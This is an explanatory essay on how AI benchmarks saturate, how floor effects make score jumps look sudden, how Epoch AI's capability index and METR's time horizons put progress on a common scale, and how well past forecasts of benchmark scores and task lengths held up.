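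Akhtar and colleagues tested several common beliefs about what makes a benchmark last and rejected most of them. Benchmarks with open-ended answers resisted saturation no better than multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable only because they were newer. Benchmarks written or selected by experts held up somewhat better than others of similar age. Age and size were the most consistent predictors, with older and smaller tests more likely to have saturated, although the trend with age was weak on its own.

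The finding about size follows partly from how the saturation index is defined, because scores on larger tests have less statistical uncertainty. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 93%, the index is 0.97 for a test of 100 questions and 0.70 for one of 10,000. The index is right to reflect that larger tests separate models better, but this gives little indication of how long models will take to approach the maximum score on a large test.

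In slides on the study, Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI-1 as their example of a breakthrough ending a period of stagnation. Measuring how often and how soon this happens would require dated scores for a list of benchmarks chosen in advance, including those where scores stayed flat.

Recent launches, such as the FrontierMath Erdős set and GDPx, could go on such a list now, before anyone knows how they will turn out. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced GDPx on November 2 through the research firm SemiAnalysis. It covers eleven fields with high commercial value, such as chip design, law and biology, and the best model scored 12%.

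The scores behind that average differ by field. On the finance and legal tasks nearly every model scored exactly zero, so GDPx has a floor effect in those fields, but it can distinguish between models in others. Some of the low scores in biology, cybersecurity and alignment occur because safety filters on models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra sometimes block the tasks, so Kan and colleagues also publish a ranking that excludes these three fields. If a developer loosened its filters, the model's overall score would rise without the model becoming more capable.

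## Placing the jumps on a scale shared by many benchmarks

While the best models scored near zero on FrontierMath or ARC-AGI-2, they scored in the middle of the range on many easier tests. Results on those tests can help show whether the models had been improving steadily or suddenly sped up. But a point on one benchmark does not represent the same amount of progress as a point on another, so researchers first have to put the results on a common scale. The two best-known scales are the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from benchmark scores, and the time horizon, which the nonprofit METR uses to rate models by how long people take to do the same tasks.

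### One number per model

The index uses the S-shaped formula of Ho and colleagues, in which each model has one capability number and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. They first fitted it to about 200 models and 40 benchmarks. Most models had scores on only some of the benchmarks, so the method depends on models with scores on more than one to link the benchmarks together.

Suppose an early model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, a later model scores 50% on a hard one, and neither has been run on the other's benchmark. A third model scored 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, the third model is two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and two units below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is four units harder. Since the early and later models each scored 50% on their own benchmark, the later model is also four units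 more capable than the early one.

Estimating the slopes takes at least two linking models. If their scores are one unit of log-odds apart on the easy benchmark and two units apart on the hard one, the hard benchmark is twice as steep. A shared scale therefore lets researchers distinguish a steep benchmark from fast progress, which they can't do with scores from one benchmark. In practice, Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that best reproduce all the scores, so a model's index score can change when new results for other models come in.

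Scores near 0% or 100% link benchmarks poorly because the curve is flat there, so models of very different capability should get almost the same score. Chance also makes these scores less precise measures of capability. On a test of 300 questions, a score of 50% gives a model's log-odds to within about 0.2 either way, but a score of 2% gives it only to within about 0.8. At the rate of two units a year in the earlier worked example, 0.8 is about five months of progress. A score of zero sets an upper limit on capability but no lower limit. A new benchmark on which every model scores zero therefore adds almost nothing to the index, and a model's position depends mostly on the tests it can partly do.

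The numbers are arbitrary. Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that GPT-5 scored 2.7 in the first version and scores 150 in the current one because Epoch AI changed the units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released about fourteen months before GPT-5, scores 130 in the current version.

### The same step in two units

Epoch AI has published index scores next to FrontierMath scores for some models, including two smaller versions of GPT-5 released on the same day as the full model. The table adds the full GPT-5, under the token limit Epoch AI used at the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the six models Epoch AI tested when FrontierMath launched.

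| Model | Index | FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | under 2% |
| GPT-5 nano (high setting) | 138.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini (medium setting) | 142.0 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 25% |

The largest step on FrontierMath is the 11 points between GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, but those two models are the closest together on the index, only 3.2 points apart. The step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 nano is nearly three times as large on the index, yet the FrontierMath score rose by only 6 to 8 points. A floor effect would produce this pattern. Almost half of the index gain between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 had already happened by the time a model reached 8% on FrontierMath.

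The last step fits less well. GPT-5 is 8 index points above GPT-5 mini but only 6 points ahead on FrontierMath, where the curve should be getting steeper. With 290 problems, the margin of error on that gap is about seven points, so chance could explain this. GPT-5 mini may also be better at mathematics than its general level suggests. The index is a single number and can't reflect such differences, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may score low on it despite being very capable in its own field.

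The index also keeps working after a benchmark has filled up. GPT-6 Astra's 98% left later models almost nothing to gain on FrontierMath's Tier 4, but the index could still rank them. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### Testing for a change of pace

If the jumps on hard benchmarks came only from the shape of the score, the index should rise in a straight line through them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this in April 2026 with four measures of progress:

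- the index itself
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- a mathematics index, which Epoch AI built from individual questions in FrontierMath, the hardest level of MATH and several competition sets
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code

Researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was one straight line. Two others allowed a break, one with a line that could bend once and the other with a line for reasoning models and another for all other models. The remaining five were smooth curves that get steeper over time, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

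A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so the researchers judged the curves by their predictions. For the index, they started with the models released up to June 2024, fitted all eight curves, and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the scores of the following six months. They then added the next model and repeated this. They also tried four ways of choosing the data, such as using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases from three large developers, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

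Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, the pair of lines gave the best predictions. Reasoning models made a one-time jump above the old trend, then improved two to three times as fast as other models had. This agrees with the near-doubling in the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues dated to April 2024.

Progress on WeirdML V2 did not speed up, and a single straight line fitted the data best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers' recent training has not targeted these conditions. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a modest change.

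FrontierMath came out in November 2024, so nearly all of its results come from the faster period. In the earlier worked example, the score took four years to climb from 2% to 98%. If the models improved two to three times as fast, the climb would take between sixteen months and two years, which is close to what happened on several hard benchmarks. The curve would still be S-shaped because the score is bounded, but on this evidence, much of the climb's speed comes from how fast the models improved.

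However, the three measures that sped up are not fully independent. The mathematics index includes both parts of FrontierMath, and all three lean toward programming and mathematics, where software can check answers, so developers can train models on huge numbers of graded attempts. Epoch AI also can't tell whether reasoning itself caused the speed-up, because developers began using more computation on each answer and relying more on reinforcement learning within the same few months. Several of the smooth curves did nearly as well as the pair of lines on individual measures, so the data support a speed-up much better than a sudden break.

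### Task length as a measure of difficulty

METR's scale starts from people instead of benchmarks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays experienced professionals to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. When there are no reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate or a time from quality checks. Each model then tries every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results:

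chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person takes to do the task, and *a* sets how quickly the model's success falls off as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. With a = 1, the chance of success is *h*/(*h* + *t*). A model with a two-hour horizon would then succeed on 89% of 15-minute tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks and 11% of 16-hour tasks.

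Models usually finish tasks much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for two hours. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks instead of being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

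Task length lets METR build one test with very easy and very hard parts. The summary *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) describes the original set as 170 tasks that took people between 2 seconds and 8 hours. The test gave usable results for both GPT-2, which had a horizon of about 2 seconds, and o3, which had a horizon of about 2 hours six years later.

A made-up example shows how much the spread of task lengths matters. Four successive models each have a horizon eight times as long as the last. One benchmark contains only 256-minute tasks, and the other is an even mix of tasks lasting 0.5, 4, 32 and 256 minutes.

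| Time horizon | Score on 256-minute tasks only | Score on the mix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.4% | 23% |
| 8 minutes | 3% | 46% |
| 64 minutes | 20% | 70% |
| 512 minutes | 67% | 90% |

The fourth model's score on the first benchmark would be reported in headlines as a breakthrough, but the same model makes the smallest gain of the series on the mix. The only difference is which tasks the benchmark's makers included.

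METR's real results behave much like the mix. Lewis plotted the plain share of tasks that each model completed, and the graph looked almost the same as METR's graph of horizons on a logarithmic scale. Each 6-point increase in score corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon.

### Blurred estimates at the top

A wide spread of task difficulty removes the floor, but models can still reach the ceiling. By early 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks, and few long ones were left to separate them. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom, or about three and a half doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, the interval covers over a year of progress. METR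 has since warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that set of tasks.

Longer tasks are also more likely to have a guessed human time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler reworked METR's numbers to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the variation between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate, so the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon. The trend could still be off if METR's more skilled workers did the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look too short. ErnestScribbler did not have the data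 to check this.

In November 2026, METR responded to the ceiling with a new set of tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

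A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter than in earlier years. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By this measure, progress is now nearly twice as fast as the historical rate, though some of the latest change could come from METR's changes to the tasks.

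The update also has a floor effect. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff judged none of the designs useful. A count of zero can't show whether the latest models came closer than older ones. On another task that calls for judgment, scoring philosophical arguments, the models did worse than people but well enough for their performance to be measured.

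### The missing unit

A change of pace is meaningful only on a scale with equal steps. Going from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius, for example, is the same increase as going from 30 to 40. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better. Stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others keeps the models in the same order but can create or remove a jump.

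How large a jump looks depends on the scale used to measure it. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, this gain of 426 is larger than all earlier progress combined. But it is only 1.3 doublings, about a tenth of the roughly 13 doublings between GPT-2 in 2019 and Opus 4.5.

Few people would accept the first description, so doublings seem the better choice. Lewis gives a further reason to prefer them, which is that the time people take grows exponentially with difficulty. Someone who can do an algebra exercise in a minute may need weeks of study for a problem that a doctoral student solves in an afternoon, though most people would not call the student thousands of times better at mathematics. If human time grows this way, an exponential rise in the horizon could reflect steady growth in ability.

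Even doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of the time humans need. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon of a steadily improving model would seem to jump from 3 to 30 minutes and then grow more slowly.

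The index doesn't rely on how long tasks take humans, but the size of its steps depends on the assumed curve. Under the logistic curve, going from 2% to 5% takes as much improvement as going from 50% to 73%. Under a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the first gain takes about an eighth as much improvement as the second. Ho and colleagues tried both curves, and Lewis notes that they fitted the scores equally well. The logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variation and the straight line 86.8%. So we can't tell from the data how large an improvement it takes to leave the floor of a benchmark.

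The choice of curve matters less for the whole index than for a single benchmark, because most models have some scores in the middle of the range, where the two curves nearly agree. Lewis accepts that the choice changes only the fine detail, and is more worried about which benchmarks are included. Benchmark makers choose questions that will separate current models, and when reasoning models appeared in 2024, they produced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Adding those tests tilts the index toward what reasoning models do best. Progress would then seem to speed up partly because the meaning of "capability" had changed.

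Lewis found some support for this in Epoch AI's data. Benchmarks from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones, and about twice as steep without a correction that pulls extreme slopes together. The formula is meant to allow for steeper benchmarks, but it can only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, because the slopes would look the same if benchmarks had become steeper and the index had corrected for it properly.

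### Agreement between the scales

The main reply to this objection is that two scales built in quite different ways both show progress speeding up in 2024. Epoch AI infers the difficulty of its benchmarks from models' scores, while METR measures the difficulty of a task by timing people on it before any model has tried it. A quirk in one method should not appear in the other.

Lewis answers that the two may share a quirk. About a quarter of the tasks in METR's older set are very short, such as single steps in writing software, and nearly all the rest are longer and come from a separate collection. Progress on METR's graph speeds up just as models move from the short tasks to the long ones. A long task is roughly a chain of short ones that all have to go right, so a constant rate of improvement would produce a shallow line across the short tasks and a steeper one across the long tasks.

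Changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes surprisingly lowers its estimated horizon by about a quarter, which supports the idea that the two groups behave differently. METR fits one curve to both groups, so perfect results on the short tasks make the curve steeper, and it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The estimated horizon of a model near the top therefore depends partly on its results on tasks that are far too easy for it.

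WeirdML V2 fits both explanations, so it does not help decide between them. Lewis points out that it is a single benchmark with a fairly shallow slope, so it does not join old tests to new ones and should show no bend if the bend is an artifact. Epoch AI's explanation, that developers did not train for such conditions, also predicts no bend. A better test would give old and new models one fixed set of questions, spread evenly in difficulty and chosen before reasoning models existed. Few such tests could still challenge models in 2026.

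Some of the agreement should hold despite Lewis's criticism. The tilt toward reasoning tests can explain part of a bend in 2024, but it less easily explains a second speed-up among models that all reason. METR looked for such a speed-up inside Anthropic, using the company's own version of the index. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that progress was about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the factor at 1.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a range of about 1.3 to 3 and a longer comparison period that starts in March 2024.

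Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public time horizon also indicates that progress sped up, but by less. Its doubling time fell from about 135 days in 2025 to about 110 in late 2026, which is only 1.2 times as fast. Part of this difference may arise because METR's chart covers every developer, while the assessment covers only Anthropic.

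One way to avoid the problem of the missing unit is to measure quantities that already have one. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay that makes a similar case using FrontierMath as its example, recommends tracking concrete milestones, how widely people use AI, and its economic effects. Lewis also considers economic measures the least bad option because they best avoid the question of what AI capability means.

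Evidence from real work suggests a slower rise. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work with horizons extrapolated from the same models' index scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not change the growth rate, but OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

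The speed-up since 2024 may therefore apply mainly to tasks whose answers software can check. FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI all consist of such tasks, so a real increase in pace probably contributed to the steep rise in their scores, even if AI has improved more slowly at work in general.

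## Forecasts made while scores were still low

If AI progress sped up in 2024, forecasters who relied on the earlier trend would probably have guessed too low. But on a hard benchmark, forecasters can also guess too low when the pace hasn't changed, because scores near zero give them little to extrapolate from.

### Extrapolating from near zero

In the earlier example of steady progress, the half-yearly scores were 2, 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98%. A straight line through the first two predicts 14% in year 2 and 26% in year 4, when the true scores are 50% and 98%. A line through 27% and 50%, in the middle of the curve, gives forecasts that are too high. It predicts 96% a year later, when the true score is 88%, and an impossible 119% half a year after that.

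A forecaster who knows about the S-shape can draw the line through the log-odds instead, but the forecast then depends heavily on chance. Suppose the test has 300 questions, so the first two models should get about 6 and 15 right. Ordinary luck could easily give them 8 and 11, in which case the line predicts 9% in year 2, or 4 and 17, in which case it predicts 84%.

Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks on their scale because few models had done well on them. They compare this to David Owen's point in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) that forecasting is especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the curve. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Owen could predict models' average performance on BIG-bench from training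 computation, but not their performance on individual tasks.

### The MATH forecasts

In August 2021, the best score on MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems, was 6.9%. Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group at Berkeley had created MATH, commissioned forecasts for it and three other benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted a best score of 12.7% on MATH by June 30, 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, which they had considered very unlikely (Steinhardt, *AI forecasting one year in*, 2022).

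The forecasters had also predicted a little over 50% for 2025, which Steinhardt thought surprisingly high. Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, separately gave only about a one-in-four chance that the 2026 score would be above 50.3%.

Most of this miss remains after correcting for the wrong curve. In log-odds, the Hypermind forecasters expected a gain of 0.7, and the actual gain was 2.6. The record came from Minerva, a language model further trained on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. A commenter on Steinhardt's post recalls that when the forecasters made their predictions, the only published results came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without step-by-step reasoning. The forecasters could learn little from those low scores about what a model could do with better training and prompting.

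The Minerva result came out on the day the forecasts were due to be scored. A day earlier, the best score was still about 7%, so the same forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Forecasters had to predict when someone would publish a result as well as how good models would be.

The commenter suggested looking at how scores on other benchmarks had changed soon after launch. Scores on LAMBADA, for example, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who knew of such cases might have given a large jump on MATH a reasonable chance without knowing what would cause it.

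The next year's forecasts were better. In July 2022 Steinhardt predicted the MATH score for June 2023, and the result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). In another tournament, generalist forecasters with strong records had initially given a 5% chance that the score would exceed 55% in 2024. They had not taken Minerva into account, and the score passed 55% a year early.

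The second forecast was probably easier because scores started at 50% instead of 7%, but forecasters had also just learned how badly they could underestimate progress. Large misses also happened without a floor effect. On MMLU, where the best models were already well above chance, the Hypermind forecast for 2022 was 57.1% and the result was about 68%. The 2023 result was again far outside Hypermind's predicted range. However, progress on recognizing deliberately altered images was somewhat slower than the forecasters expected.

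### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a site about AI trends, asked 421 people what AI benchmark scores they expected a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers with the results. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used a formula to predict January 2026 scores on three of the same benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Survey median | Formula | Result |
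|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |

The survey's forecast for FrontierMath looks almost perfect because it combines forecasts that were too low with others that were too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%, a jump from the earlier score near the floor. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% too high after it.

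Cotra's own survey answers, from December 13, 2024, a week before the o3 announcement, show a similar pattern. Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that they were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. FrontierMath was also the only one of the five with a score near zero.

The Epoch AI researcher who reviewed the survey had also overestimated progress. In May 2025, the researcher expected the top FrontierMath score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year and thought even 75% was reasonable. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could do most graduate-level work might solve three-quarters of the test. The researcher now thinks these levels were a poor guide to which problems models could solve, and regrets giving o3's jump too much weight.

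Half of these respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, which is not typical of AI researchers. The median forecast might have been lower in a survey of the whole field. Respondents with the shortest timelines expected faster progress on the benchmarks, but their forecasts were no more accurate than the others'.

Pimpale and colleagues tried to avoid the limits of bounded scores by first forecasting Chatbot Arena ratings, which are unbounded. Chatbot Arena rates models by asking people which of two replies they prefer. The researchers extended the trend in the best models' ratings as a straight line, then used an S-shaped curve to convert the ratings into benchmark scores. On older benchmarks, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from release dates.

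They warned that the formula did not account for reasoning models and might therefore be too cautious. Its forecasts were too low on Cybench and RE-Bench but too high on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that models would most likely match experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The best model had passed that level by the end of 2025, although the result covers only five of the seven tasks. An interval of almost eight years is hard to prove wrong, but it reflects how little they could infer from the early scores.

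### The projection of 70% on FrontierMath

In October 2025, when the best single run on Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath had scored 29%, Epoch AI projected that scores would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. This seemed plausible because Epoch had found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once by some model. If further training made models reliable on those problems, their scores would rise most of the way to 70%.

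Whether the projection came true depends on the version of the test. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected problems in June 2026. On the original problems, GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% in March was among the highest scores, and errors in the answer key may have made 70% impossible. If so, the projection was higher than any model could score on the original test, but it still underestimated the mathematics that models could do.

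In January 2026, Cotra expected a score of about 80% on the same test by the end of the year. Models passed that level about six months early, but only after the corrections.

### Task length in 2025 and 2026

METR's time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but forecasts of it have also missed in both directions. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that developers would greatly scale up reinforcement learning in 2025 and that progress would be very fast, perhaps leading to a horizon of 8 hours by August, nearly saturated scores on SWE-bench Verified, and 75 to 80% on Cybench. GPT-5, the latest large release, had a horizon of only a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

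But Greenblatt's scenario was wrong by only about six months on the time horizon, and by less on Cybench. Cybench scores reached 82% by the end of the year, and Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026.

Greenblatt then lowered expectations too far, forecasting that the horizon would double about every 170 days for the next two years. Starting from GPT-5, that gives a horizon of about 15 hours by mid-November 2026. METR's results that month, on a new set of tasks, suggested one closer to a working week.

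Cotra also guessed too low in January 2026. The longest measured horizon was then 4 hours and 49 minutes, and extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. To allow for a possible speed-up, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

By March, Cotra thought the January forecast was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time, and Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. If a working week means about 40 hours, November's results were well above the January median and well below the March guess. The comparison is loose because METR had changed the tasks, and the January forecast was for the old set, which could not measure such long horizons accurately.

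Other forecasters were more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about the horizon at an 80% success rate, which was 1.5 hours in April 2026. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among people with excellent forecasting records. Both forecasts imply a doubling about every seven months, the long-run historical pace. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that two of the project's forecasters had already shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. At the pace METR reported in November, 1.5 hours in April would become about 7.5 hours by the end of December.

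Cotra had also forecast ten specific achievements for 2026, rating five as 80% likely and five as 20% likely. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) judged that such milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than expected. Mathematics was furthest ahead of expectations, with several AI systems earning perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and notes that this probably made them easier for AI too.

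### Predicting scores from smaller models

Researchers who train their own models can avoid some of these problems, because they know how much computation each model used and can keep the training data fixed. Even so, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of 46 tasks (39%). On some of the other tasks, scores stayed flat and then rose sharply, which is the pattern a floor effect would produce. On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, or showed no clear trend.

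Small changes to an experiment could also change the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another, which used a different number of answer options. Forecasters therefore can't assume that a clean trend in one setup will hold in another.

Multiple-choice tests add another difficulty because scores also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues found that models that gave the correct answer the same probability could differ by several orders of magnitude in the probability they gave to wrong ones. These differences don't cancel out over many questions, because a model gets a question wrong if any single wrong option is more probable than the correct one. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow, so researchers might be able to fit a separate trend to each wrong option on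 each question. Schaeffer and colleagues left that to future work.

On hard reasoning tasks, small models and early training checkpoints may all have the same accuracy, which leaves nothing to fit a curve to. Newer research therefore uses more informative measures than the score. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model predicts each next token of an expert's solution, because a model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict many of the right steps. One such measure is whether the expert's token is among the model's top five predictions. The measures can also give more weight to tokens that are rare or that the model is unsure about.

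They combined 80 such measures to rank 18 reasoning models on tests they had not used to choose the combination. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the models' true ranking, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss on ordinary web text. Within a training run, the measures also predicted accuracy across an 18-fold increase in computation with about half the error of existing methods. The measures could help developers see progress below a benchmark's floor, but outsiders usually can't get the token probabilities of commercial models.

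The S-shaped curve seems to be a reasonable choice. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that it described the best commercial models' scores on GPQA Diamond about as well as a more flexible curve did. However, a curve that fits a full set of scores may be impossible to predict from the lowest ones.

### What a missed forecast can show

A forecast may miss because the forecaster used a poor curve, developers found an unexpected method, or the pace of progress changed. The size of the miss on one benchmark isn't enough to identify the cause, but a broader index can help. Ho and colleagues found that extending their index in a straight line from September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, would have slightly underestimated the best models of the following year.

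FrontierMath scores rose from under 2% to 25% or more in that period, which most people would consider more than a slight surprise. Much of the surprise therefore probably came from the benchmark's floor and from especially large gains in mathematics. Some of it came from faster progress in general, since even the index line was too low.

It can also take a long time to tell a one-time step from a lasting change of pace. In August 2025 Greenblatt noted that the year's time horizons were consistent with a single bump at o3's release, followed by progress at close to the historical rate. Someone who expected steady progress before o3 would have been surprised in either case, and only the later models could show that the faster pace had lasted.

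An accurate forecast doesn't show that progress was smooth, either. The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was within a percentage point of the result, even though the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 25% in a single announcement during that period. People can also badly underestimate growth even where there is no floor. The same respondents expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI estimates that revenue still grew about 4.8-fold in a year, when many respondents had expected it to double or triple.
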